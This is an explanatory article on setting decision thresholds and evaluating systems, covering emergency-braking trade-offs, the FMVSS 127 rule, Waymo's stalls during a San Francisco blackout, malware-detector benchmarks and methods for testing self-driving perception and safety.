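Suppose the harm of a collision is proportional to the square of the impact speed, and hitting a pedestrian does ten times as much harm as hitting a stopped car at the same speed. Suppose also that hard braking by itself does as much harm as a 5 mph collision with a car. At 45 mph with a clear road behind, the threshold for a stopped car is then $5^2/45^2$, or 1.2%. If a driver is following one second behind and takes 1.5 seconds to react, $B$ also includes the harm of the resulting rear-end collision.

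| Speed | Pedestrian, clear behind | Pedestrian, car one second behind | Stopped car, clear behind | Stopped car, car one second behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 0.4% | 6.6% | 4% | 66% |
| 45 mph | 0.12% | 2.8% | 1.2% | 28% |
| 70 mph | 0.05% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 11% |

A fixed threshold of 5% would be too high in some situations and too low in others. At 45 mph with nobody behind, it would let the car continue towards something with a 4% chance of being a pedestrian. At 25 mph with a car close behind, it would make the car brake hard for something with only a 10% chance of being a stopped vehicle. Hitting a cardboard box may do less harm than braking hard, in which case the car shouldn't brake hard even if the box is certain to be there.

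The threshold is lower at higher speeds because faster collisions do more harm, although a faster car also has weaker evidence when it has to decide.

These percentages depend on invented costs, which a designer would have to replace with estimates from crash data. The example also compares only hard braking with no braking. Gentle braking would often be better than either, especially with a car close behind.

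A more serious objection is that the calculation gives a pedestrian less protection because another driver is following too closely. It gives harm to that driver, who could have left more room, the same weight as harm to the pedestrian. A designer could reasonably give the driver's harm less weight, but passengers in the following car did not choose the gap, so ignoring that car altogether would be hard to defend.

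### The US rule on automatic emergency braking

In May 2024 NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which requires emergency braking and collision warnings on new cars and light trucks. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph. It must also brake automatically for an imminent collision with a vehicle at up to 90 mph or with a pedestrian at up to 45 mph, and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. At 0.7 g, stopping from 62 mph takes about 56 metres, so a car approaching a stationary vehicle at that speed has to decide to brake at least that far away.

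The standard also limits false activations (Jacob, 2026, *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*). In one test, the car drives over a steel plate like those that cover trenches in roadworks. In another, it drives between two parked cars. In both tests, automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g of deceleration. Both situations could plausibly cause false alarms, but a system could pass and still brake for the shadows that Tesla drivers reported. A few test runs are also unlikely to reveal an error that happens once in 100,000 miles.

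NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. The Honda figures allow a rough comparison with the harm from false alarms. If the 3 million CR-Vs and Accords had been on the road for four years on average, 93 injury incidents would be about 8 per million vehicles a year. At that rate, a national fleet of 280 million would have about 2,200 a year, roughly a tenth of the injuries that NHTSA expected to prevent. The true figure could be higher, because many injuries may go unreported, or lower, because NHTSA investigated these models after complaints and they may be worse than average.

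Carmakers object to the standard. John Bozzella, president of their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, said it would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers" and make vehicles more expensive. NHTSA made limited changes in November 2024, and the group challenged the standard in court in January 2025. The court has kept the case on hold since February 2025 while the government reviews the rule.

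On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed giving manufacturers two more years to comply. The deadline would move from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031 for major manufacturers, and from 1 September 2030 to 1 September 2032 for small-volume manufacturers. The earlier dates remain in force unless NHTSA adopts the proposal, although some trade publications described the extension as already decided.

In NHTSA's preliminary tests, 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speeds or in low light. Making their automatic emergency braking more sensitive could reduce these misses but also produce more false alarms. NHTSA has proposed delaying its braking requirements by two years. Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory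 Automatic Emergency Brakes* reports that the agency is inviting evidence on whether the requirements are practical, and might reconsider them if unexpected braking proves to be a significant safety risk.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo robotaxis stopped at intersections with their hazard lights flashing. The company's software normally treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. But Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that the replies were delayed. Waymo had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its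 fleet was smaller.

It makes sense for a car to ask for help at one confusing intersection, but a power cut leads many cars to ask at the same time. Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty for its whole fleet at any given time, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. Suppose 800 cars each reach a dark signal every two minutes, and each request takes a worker one minute. Forty workers can keep up if 10% of crossings prompt a request, but at 20%, 80 requests arrive each minute, more than 70 workers can answer. Some cars then have to wait, and each may hold up the traffic behind it.

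Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages, each lasting at least two minutes, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. A spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of the company's cars had entered the affected area, so some must have stopped more than once. In a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo said the total might also include ordinary stops in traffic.

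The harm to emergency services is clearer. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars manually, and first responders retrieved at least two of them. Some robotaxis also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a research center on technology and law, observed that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car independently.

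A standstill can therefore do serious harm without a collision, and the harm grows when many cars stop together. The cars still had reason to check before crossing dark intersections, because a wrong decision there could have killed someone. Pulling over would have avoided some of the blockage. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without cellular service, and blamed regulations that required a connection. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, instead argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

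Waymo paused its service at 6 pm that day and later began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. With an outage identified as the reason for the dark signals, the cars could make fewer unnecessary requests without becoming less careful. They would still need to detect drivers who failed to take turns.

Waymo cars added to gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie asked California for statewide standards covering major events and emergencies. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026), published later that month, describes proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders.

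## How malware detectors are tested

Researchers test a malware detector by running it on files they have already labelled malicious or clean and counting its misses and false alarms. These counts are a poor guide to real use if the detector's threshold would produce more false alarms than customers tolerate, or if the detector was trained on malware that appeared only after a real product would have shipped.

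### Detection at a fixed false positive rate

A detector can reach any detection rate if its threshold is low enough, so a detection rate is meaningful only alongside a false positive rate. Researchers usually fix the false positive rate first by setting the threshold so that, for example, 0.1% of clean files score above it. They then report the share of malicious files that also score above it.

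The fixed false positive rate has to be very low because antivirus software checks so many clean files. It should also be close to the rate the product will use, because a detector can catch far less malware at 0.1% than at 1%. Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, trained a detector for Windows programs that caught 97.50% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%, but 91.25% at 0.1%. At the lower rate, it missed about 88 of every 1,000 malicious files, up from 25.

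Many papers instead summarise a detector by its *ROC AUC*, the area under the ROC curve. This equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The area covers every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, almost all of which are too high for an antivirus company. Rates below 0.1% make up only a thousandth of the range. A detector that caught no malware at those rates and all malware at higher ones would be useless to a company that needed a rate below 0.1%. Its ROC AUC would still be 0.999, slightly higher than the 0.9984 of Vieira and colleagues' detector.

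The threshold should not be set on the test files either, as Arp and colleagues warned. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) cites a recommendation from earlier research to set it on separate validation files, at a very low false positive rate. The false positive rate is then measured on the test files, where it may differ from the target.

### How many clean files a test needs

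At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a test with 3,000 clean files should produce about three false alarms. By chance alone it could easily produce one or six, which would put the measured rate anywhere from 0.03% to 0.2%. If the true rate is $f$ and the tester wants a 95% margin of error of $m$ as a fraction of that rate, the number of independent clean files needed is about

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\,(1-f)}{f\,m^2}.$$

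| Margin of error | Expected false alarms | Clean files to measure 0.1% | Clean files to measure 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±50% | 15 | 15,400 | 154,000 |
| ±20% | 96 | 96,000 | 960,000 |
| ±10% | 384 | 384,000 | 3.84 million |

The precision of a measured false-alarm rate depends almost entirely on the number of false alarms, so measuring a rate ten times lower equally precisely takes ten times as many files. These file counts are much larger than the 2,995 that the Neyman-Pearson method needs for a cap of 0.1%, but that method shows only that the rate is probably below the cap.

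A detection rate is easier to measure because malware is common in a test set. About 1,800 malicious files are enough to measure a rate of 95% to within one percentage point.

The formula assumes that each clean file is an independent test. But a detector that flags a particular installer may flag every program that uses it, and 50 such programs provide little more information than one. The formula also counts every clean file equally, although a false alarm on a Windows component does far more harm than one on a program that ten people use, as McAfee's 2010 update showed. A company therefore needs to check separately that its detector does not flag the most widely used files.

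### What EMBER2024 measures

The EMBER2024 benchmark has enough clean files to measure fairly low false positive rates. Joyce and colleagues collected its 3,238,315 files over 64 weeks, from September 2023 to December 2024. Files from the first 52 weeks form the training set, and those from the last 12 weeks form the test set. The test set has 303,000 clean files and 303,000 malicious ones. The remaining 6,315 files are a separate set of hard cases.

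The researchers trained a detector with LightGBM, software that builds hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The detector caught 94.48% of the malware in the test set at a false positive rate of 1%. They did not tune the model, so a commercial detector might do better. However, they took the threshold from the test set's ROC curve, and a company releasing the detector in September 2024 would have had to choose one without the test files.

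Joyce and colleagues observe that many malware detection tasks need false positive rates below 0.1%, so their headline rate of 1% is at least ten times too high for those tasks. The test set is large enough to support a stricter rate. A rate of 0.1% would produce 303 false alarms, with a margin of error of about 11%, and a rate of 0.01% would produce about 30, with a margin of about 36%. There is less data for individual file types. For example, the 6,000 clean PDF files in the test set would produce six false alarms at 0.1%.

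The paper gives two values for the detector's ROC AUC, 0.9949 in the text and 0.9969 in a table, although both describe a model trained on all the training files and tested on all the test files. An AUC of 0.9949 means that the detector ranks the clean file as more likely to be malicious in 51 of every 10,000 pairs of one malicious and one clean file, compared with 31 at 0.9969. The difference is as large as the gap between the published scores for two earlier benchmarks, 0.996 for EMBER2018 and 0.998 for SOREL-20M, so anyone comparing a new model with this detector should rerun the detector.

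The labels also limit what the benchmark can measure. Joyce and colleagues scanned each file again at least 30 days after it first appeared on VirusTotal. They labelled it clean if no antivirus product detected it and malicious if at least five unrelated products did, and they discarded the files in between. This makes the labels more reliable but removes many of the cases that are hardest to judge, which is why Arp and colleagues advise against removing files with uncertain labels from a test set. Some files labelled clean may also be malware that every product still missed. If one in 3,000 of the files labelled clean were malware, a detector that caught all 101 of them would have those detections counted as false alarms, using up a third of the total that a 0.1% rate allows.

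### Malware that other products missed

Joyce and colleagues combined the 6,315 hard cases, which every product on VirusTotal had at first missed, with the clean test files. On this set, the detector's *precision-recall AUC*, the area under a curve that plots precision against the detection rate, was 0.5722, compared with 0.9971 on the ordinary test set.

Part of this drop occurs because only 2% of the files in this test were malicious, compared with half in the ordinary test, which lowers precision. But the ROC AUC, which does not depend on the proportion of malware, also fell, from 0.9969 to 0.9542. The detector therefore ranked a benign file above a malicious one about 15 times as often, so these files are much harder to detect. The proportion of malware also affects comparisons between file types. The specialised detectors for Android apps and PDF files had nearly the same ROC AUC on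 the hard cases, 0.9101 and 0.9066. Their precision-recall AUCs were 0.2374 and 0.7841, probably in large part because malware made up about 1% of the Android files and 12% of the PDF files.

A second experiment tested the detector on 2,709 malware files from 75 families, or groups of related programs, that were not in the training set. With the same clean files as before, the precision-recall AUC was 0.8992. Malware was even rarer in this test than in the test of hard cases, which should have lowered the score. Files that had already evaded other products were therefore harder for the detector than files from new families.

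Neither test shows how often a customer would encounter such malware. Joyce and colleagues chose the hard cases because other products had missed them, so the result doesn't measure performance on the average file. The overall detection rate is also biased, because twelve families account for 34% of the malicious files in the training and test sets. A detector can have a high overall rate by recognising common families and still miss most of the rare ones, including any that an attacker has written for a single target.

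### Training on the future

Malware and ordinary software both change, so a detector's training data goes out of date. This is called *concept drift*, and an experiment can hide it by training the detector on files that are newer than some of the test files. Suppose a new malware family appears in June. If researchers shuffle a year's files and split them at random, some of the family's files end up in the training set and others in the test set. The detector then recognises the family in the test, although the training data for a product released in May could not have included it.

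*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2019), a study of bias in experiments on Android malware, set out rules to prevent this. Its central rule is that training files must be older than test files. Researchers can then divide the test files into successive periods and measure how performance changes after release, instead of reporting a single average.

The ages of the clean files matter too. BODMAS, a public set of Windows programs, has malware from August 2019 to September 2020 but clean files from 2007 to 2020. A detector trained on the whole set could learn that old programs are harmless, which would help it in the test but not against new software. To avoid this, *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) plans to use only the clean files from the period in which the malware appeared.

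Researchers often used to train detectors on files newer than the ones they tested them on. Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers from the four leading security conferences, published over about ten years, for ten methodological pitfalls. They found at least three in every paper. In 73% of the papers, the researchers had used information that would not have been available in practice, in at least part of the work. This pitfall, called data snooping, includes ignoring the order of files in time, but also choosing features with the help of the test set and removing outliers using statistics from the whole data set. In 90% of the papers, the data did not properly represent the real problem. The papers discussed only 22% of the pitfalls found in them.

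The review's figures describe work from before 2021 in several areas of security research, so they are not an estimate of how many current malware papers have the same flaws. Newer benchmarks such as EMBER2024 order their files by time.

The difference can be very large. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) assembled 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. They compared a random split with tests on apps from later years than the training data. The table gives average results for LightGBM with static features, which can be read from an app's files without running it.

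| Test files | F1 score | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.92 | 0.984 |
| Short time gap | 0.40 | 0.823 |
| Long time gap | 0.36 | 0.840 |

The detector would have looked excellent if tested only on the random split. With a short gap, its F1 score fell by more than half and it ranked files much less accurately. With a longer gap, the F1 score fell again but the ranking did not get worse, so something else must have caused the second drop, such as a threshold that no longer suited the scores or a change in the share of malware.

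These results vary widely. The F1 score at a short gap had a standard deviation of 0.32, so the average includes both good and terrible years. The experiment may also overstate how much a commercial product would decline. Kamol and colleagues chose the static features from 2013 apps alone, so their detectors could not use any permission or function that first appeared later. A company that updated its features and retrained its model every month would not have this limitation.

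### When a threshold stops meaning what it did

A detector can keep ranking files well while its false positive rate moves far from the target. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) trained a LightGBM model on three months of BODMAS data and tested it on the next eleven. Its ROC AUC never fell below 0.9986, but the threshold set to flag 0.1% of clean files flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. A company that relied on the ROC AUC would have missed this increase, and its customers would have had up to six times as many false alarms as it had planned for.

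The experiment comes from a single-author preprint, and BODMAS is small for measuring such low rates. Even if all 77,142 of its clean files came from the 14 months in which the malware appeared, an average month would have about 5,500 of them. A rate of 0.1% would then mean five or six false alarms, and 0.62% would mean about 34, too large an increase for chance to explain if the files were independent. But they may not have been independent, because one newly released package could contain many programs that trigger the same false alarm. The result shows convincingly that a fixed threshold can fail, but the size of the increase may be specific to these files.

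Misses increased for a different reason, as malware from families that the model had never seen grew from 1.3% of a month's malware to 18%. The model detected between 70% and 96% of this malware, compared with 97% to 99% for known families. If the 18% share had coincided with the 70% detection rate, unseen families would have caused most of that month's misses.

Retraining every month kept the detection rate between 96% and 99.5%. But each new model needs a new threshold, and setting one requires recent clean files. To measure a false positive rate of 0.1% to within 20%, a company would need about 96,000 clean files each time. Large vendors can collect that many, but a small company or a university group may struggle to.

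### Files from another source

A detector may also fail on files from the same period if they come from a different source. Vieira and colleagues trained one version of their detectors on two public collections, EMBER-2018 and BODMAS, and a second version on the same collections plus files with deliberately obscured code. They tested both versions on other collections, including TRITIUM, which contains real threats from 2022, and INFERNO, which contains malware built with tools that security testers use to imitate attackers.

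The 91.25% detection rate at 0.1% false positives comes from test files in the same two collections as the training data. Vieira and colleagues called it suitable for use in companies, but a company's files would come from neither collection. The headline of a 2026 Help Net Security article, *Malware detectors trained on one dataset often stumble on another*, describes this problem. Vieira and colleagues also concluded that small detectors of this kind could run on users' machines if developers carefully analyse how obscured code changes the features.

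In an earlier experiment that Vieira and colleagues cite, classifiers trained on older public collections had a ROC AUC of 0.913 on TRITIUM and 0.961 on INFERNO, whereas detectors often exceed 0.99 on files from their own collection. Drift explains part of the gap, since the newer files date from several years after much of the training data. INFERNO is also too small to test detectors reliably at a low false positive rate. With 1,432 clean files, a rate of 0.1% allows only one false alarm, so a single unusual program can determine the threshold.

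One reason detectors transfer poorly is that they may learn how researchers assembled a collection instead of what makes a file malicious. Arp and colleagues' classifier, for example, relied on the address of Google's app store. In *Simplicity Performs, But Should It?*, Bettaieb, D’hooge and colleagues (2025) found that a few dominant features bias results in several malware data sets. They recommend comparing every new model with very simple ones, such as *1R*, which classifies files by a single feature. If a rule that simple does nearly as well as a neural network, the benchmark may be too easy to show whether the network has learned anything useful.

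### Four commercial products

Academic benchmarks mostly test single models rather than the complete products that customers buy. In *Beyond the Hype*, Bridges, Oesch and colleagues (2022) tested four commercial detectors for an organisation deciding what to buy. The team, which included seven researchers from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, delivered 2,554 malicious and 982 clean files to computers on an isolated network. Two products ran on the computers, one using *signatures* (patterns from known malware) and the other machine learning. The other two inspected network traffic with machine learning, and one of them also ran files in a sandbox. The vendors allowed publication only if they remained anonymous.

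The researchers also made 403 "zero-day" malicious programs, which no vendor could have seen before. The table shows the share of malware that each product detected and its number of false alarms, which is calculated from the product's published precision and detection rate.

| Product | All malware detected | Zero-day malware detected | False alarms on 982 clean files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, signatures | 34.2% | 3.5% | 0 |
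| Computer, machine learning | 33.9% | 48.6% | 29 |
| Network, without running files | 55.2% | 39.5% | 63 |
| Network, with sandbox | 54.3% | 55.3% | 7 |

All four products missed 37% of the malware. Machine learning helped with new programs, since each of the three products that used it detected more than ten times as many zero-day files as the signature-based product.

In the test by Bridges and colleagues, 72% of the files were malicious, and at that base rate even a detector with many false alarms has high precision. The researchers described the products' precision, which ranged from 95.7% to 100%, as nearly perfect. One network product falsely flagged 63 files, or 6.4% of the clean ones. All 63 were 32-bit Windows programs, and the test had only 200 clean examples of those, so the product flagged nearly a third of them. If one file in a thousand were malicious, fewer than 1% of the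 product's alarms would be correct.

Ordinary programs would probably have caused fewer false alarms, because the researchers deliberately included clean files that had confused another detector. The signature product raised no false alarms in the test, but its actual false alarm rate could be up to about 0.3%.

The low detection rates also depend on the choice of files. About half of the malicious files were not Windows programs, and the machine-learning product on the computers detected none of those. Among Windows programs other than the specially made ones, it detected 85.5% of the 32-bit malware and 77.7% of the 64-bit malware. No product detected any of the 199 *polyglots*, files valid in two formats at once, such as an image that is also a Java program. The products ran without a connection to their vendors' cloud services, so the test may understate how well connected products such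 as Microsoft's detect malware.

Commercial testing firms report much better results. According to Bridges and colleagues, in April 2022 AV-TEST gave 17 of 20 products full marks for protection and put the industry's average detection of zero-day malware at 99.8%. Bridges and colleagues suspected that such tests were so easy that they could not distinguish good products from bad ones. Their own test may have been unusually hard, so neither test gives a reliable estimate of how much malware gets past a typical product. A buyer can learn more from results for each file type, weighted by how often the buyer's organisation receives that type.

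The researchers also simulated what each product would cost an organisation, including damage from attacks and the labour needed to handle alerts. Under their basic assumptions, the signature product was the better of the two products for individual computers, although it missed almost all zero-day malware. When they assumed that new and evasive malware did more damage than familiar malware, the machine-learning products saved more money.

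### Thirty models on one scale

*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 detection models for Windows programs, all trained on the same data. It gives each model four scores between 0 and 1 and ranks the models by their average. The deployment score is the F1 score on files from the same collection as the training data, which dates from 2017 or earlier. The time score is the average F1 score on programs dated from 2019 to 2022. The attack score reflects how much malware a model still detects after an attacker has altered the files, averaged over alterations of increasing size. The speed score falls as a model takes longer to judge a file.

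| Model | Deployment | Time | Attack | Speed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER GBDT | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| BBDnn | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| BBDnnRsDel | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.56 |

EMBER GBDT uses expert-designed features similar to those in EMBER2024. BBDnn and MalConv are neural networks that read a program's raw bytes. BBDnnRsDel is a version of BBDnn that classifies many randomly altered copies of each file and takes a majority vote. Based on deployment scores alone, a buyer would have no reason to prefer EMBER GBDT to MalConv, but MalConv did much worse on newer files and detected little of the altered malware.

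The equal weights are hard to justify. EMBER GBDT took about 0.14 seconds per file and MalConv about 0.02, so MalConv's speed score is 0.11 higher. In the average, this counts as much as scoring 0.11 higher on attacks. The extra time could matter in a scan of 100,000 files, where it would add more than three hours, but few people would notice it when opening a download. BBDnnRsDel took about three seconds per file and ranked 22nd, but it would rank fourth without the speed score, so it might suit an email server that can hold attachments for a few seconds. Ponte and colleagues provide an online tool that lets users choose their own weights.

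An average also allows a high score in one area to offset a low score in another. MalConv's excellent deployment score does not protect a customer from an attacker who knows that altered malware will get through. A company that expects such attacks would do better to require a minimum attack score than a high average. A company that retrains its model every month could reasonably give less weight to the time score, which measures performance on files up to about four years newer than the training data.

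Ponte and colleagues set the thresholds of six models, including EMBER GBDT, BBDnn and MalConv, for a false positive rate of 1%, which is far too high for a product on millions of computers. The other 24 models decide by majority vote and have no fixed false positive rate, so the models are not all compared at the same rate. The F1 score also understates the importance of false alarms. On a test set with equal numbers of malicious and clean files, a detector that catches 99% of malware has an F1 score of 0.990 at a false positive rate of 1% and 0.994 at 0.1%. Ten times as many false alarms lower the score by less than half a percentage point. Because the F1 score combines both errors, MalConv's time score of 0.52 could reflect missed malware, false alarms on new software, or both, which would do very different amounts of harm.

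The fall from the deployment score to the time score also reflects more than drift. The deployment test uses a random split, so its malware comes from the same period as the training data, while the later programs come from a different collection. The later programs are dated by timestamps inside the files, which malware authors can falsify, although Ponte and colleagues removed implausible ones. The scores of the six best models rose and fell from one period to the next, whereas they should have declined steadily if age were the main cause. This suggests that the change of source and the mix of files in each period also had an effect.

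EMBER GBDT would keep its lead over MalConv under most changes to the weights, but not its lead over BBDnn. It scores higher than BBDnn in every category except speed, yet BBDnn would overtake it if speed counted for about 30% of the total instead of 25%.

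## How driving systems are tested and approved

Developers test a driving system's perception on recorded scenes, and test the whole car in simulation, on test tracks and on public roads. They need the whole-car tests because the harm from a perception error depends on what the car does next, which can't be measured by counting errors on labelled examples, as malware tests do. Countries differ in how much of this evidence regulators see before the cars carry passengers.

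### Average precision

Perception researchers usually score a detector by its *mean average precision*. They first choose a rule for when a detection counts as correct. One common rule requires enough overlap between the box the detector draws around an object and the box a person drew. Another, used with the public data set nuScenes, requires the centres of the two boxes to be close together. Researchers then calculate the average precision for each class of object, which is the area under that class's precision-recall curve, and take the mean over all classes as the detector's score.

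Suppose two detectors are tested on 10 cars and 10 pedestrians, and neither raises any false alarms. One misses a car parked 80 metres away in a side street. The other misses a pedestrian crossing 20 metres ahead, whom a car travelling at 30 mph would reach in 1.5 seconds.

| Error | Average precision, cars | Average precision, pedestrians | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the parked car | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
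| Misses the pedestrian | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The two detectors have the same score, although only the second would probably cause a crash.

The score can also hide differences between false alarms. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a nuScenes example in which tracking software reported a nonexistent object about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds, or 39 frames. Average precision treats each frame separately, so it does not distinguish this error from 39 unrelated false detections that last one frame each. The single-frame errors would do much less harm in a car that brakes only after detecting an object in several successive frames.

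### Scoring errors by their effect on the plan

Philion and colleagues proposed a different kind of score in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020). They run a planner twice on the same scene, once with the true objects and once with the objects the detector reported, and measure how much the plan changes. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the planner gives to a course of action $x$ when it has the true objects, and $q(x)$ is the probability when it has the detected ones, the difference is

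$$\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

In the example above, suppose the planner would have a 90% probability of stopping if the pedestrian were on its list, but only 10% if not. Missing the pedestrian then scores 1.76. If missing the parked car only raises the probability of continuing from 90% to 92%, that error scores 0.0025, about 700 times less. Philion and colleagues found that untrained online workers' judgements of which detections were better agreed with this score significantly more often than with the existing ones.

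The result depends on the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns researchers to compare scores only if they come from the same planner, and to verify that planner first. Uber's software in Tempe, for example, did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. A planner with the same gap might barely change its plan when such a pedestrian disappeared from its list, so the miss would look harmless.

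A large change of plan is also not necessarily dangerous. If a phantom object turns a 90% probability of continuing into a 90% probability of stopping, it scores 1.76, the same as the missed pedestrian. The score therefore weights a miss and a false alarm equally when they change the plan equally, although the two errors are rarely equally serious.

Recent proposals try to measure danger more directly. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) separates safe misses from unsafe ones by counting only visible objects that matter to the car's plan. It also compares the corners of boxes instead of their centres, because planning depends on how much room the car has. If a detector gets the centre of a 12-metre lorry right but its angle wrong by 5 degrees, the ends of the box are off by about half a metre. *EPSM* (2025) combines errors in detecting objects with errors in detecting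 lanes, since either can make the other more dangerous.

A score of this kind is useful only if it predicts crashes. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) provides some evidence by comparing its metric with collision rates in a simulator where the car's actions affect what happens next. The metric measures whether the detected box covers the whole real object as seen from the car. Coverage alone would favour a detector that drew every box too large, which could make the car brake for objects beside its path, so the metric needs a separate limit on false alarms.

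### Standards that turn harm into requirements

Three voluntary standards describe how a company should derive engineering requirements from possible harms. The oldest, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions in a car's electronics and software. Engineers list what could go wrong and rate each hazard for severity (1 to 3, where 3 includes death), exposure (1 to 4, where 4 means the situation arises on almost every drive) and controllability (1 to 3, where 3 means fewer than about 90% of people could avoid the harm). The standard combines the ratings in a table that is equivalent to adding them. A total of 10 gives the strictest safety level, D, while 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. Below 7, ordinary quality control is enough.

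For driver-assistance systems, this method can lead to stricter requirements for false alarms than for misses. If automatic emergency braking fails to activate, the driver can still brake, so engineers can argue that the failure is controllable and needs no special safety level. But if the system brakes hard for no reason on a busy road, the driver behind may have no time to react. That hazard has a severity of 2, an exposure of 4 and a controllability of 3, which requires level C. In a driverless car, nobody can brake if the system fails to. Failing to brake for a stopped car then rates 3, 4 and 3, which requires level D, so a miss becomes more serious than a false alarm even if the classifier is the same.

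A classifier can also mistake a pedestrian for a bicycle when every component is working as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a fault. Engineers look for *triggering conditions*, such as low sun or an unusual vehicle, that expose a weakness in the design. They then improve the system or restrict where it may drive. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Testing can reveal unknown hazards, but it can't prove that none remain.

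UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a *safety case*, a structured argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. To support the claim that a car stops for school buses, for example, a company needs to show that the car detects the bus, recognises its signals and keeps waiting until they stop. If a remote assistant can tell the car to proceed, the company also needs evidence that assistants answer correctly. Setting out the argument this way can expose a gap between components that each passed their own tests.

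The standard sets no maximum crash rate, and the company writes its own safety argument, so the result depends on how hard an independent assessor looks for hazards it leaves out. Waymo says it uses a safety case and checks each software release against acceptance criteria before deploying it.

### How many miles are enough

Road miles are the most obvious evidence for a safety case, but proving a low death rate takes a very large number of them. If deaths occur independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the probability of none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is below $\lambda$, this probability must be no more than 5%, which gives

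$$n=\frac{\ln 20}{\lambda}=\frac{3.00}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

for the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock published this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need 12.5 years to cover the distance.

Many good fleets would fail this test, since one with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. After a single death, the same standard of proof would require 435 million miles in total. Estimating a fleet's death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, which means 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Measuring a malware detector's false positive rate that precisely also takes about 96 false alarms.

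The required distance also depends on the human rate used for comparison. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), counted 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion human-driven miles in Waymo's areas. This rate, 2.2 per 100 million miles, is high partly because a crash between two cars counts twice. To meet the requirement based on it, a fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles without being in a fatal crash. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the study's 50 million driverless miles, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result.

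Software changes are also a problem, because miles driven with an old version are good evidence about a new one only if the two behave similarly. Waymo added about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, collecting 275 million would take more than a year, and the company would update its software many times along the way.

Less serious crashes provide evidence sooner because they are more common. In Waymo's cities, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes that cause serious injury or death per million miles. About 14 million miles without such a crash would be enough to show a lower rate.

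Simulation can add evidence about rare crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with its software. It reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver. These simulations test the software on crashes that people caused, but they can't show how often it would cause the kinds of crashes that people rarely have.

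### Waymo's record against human drivers

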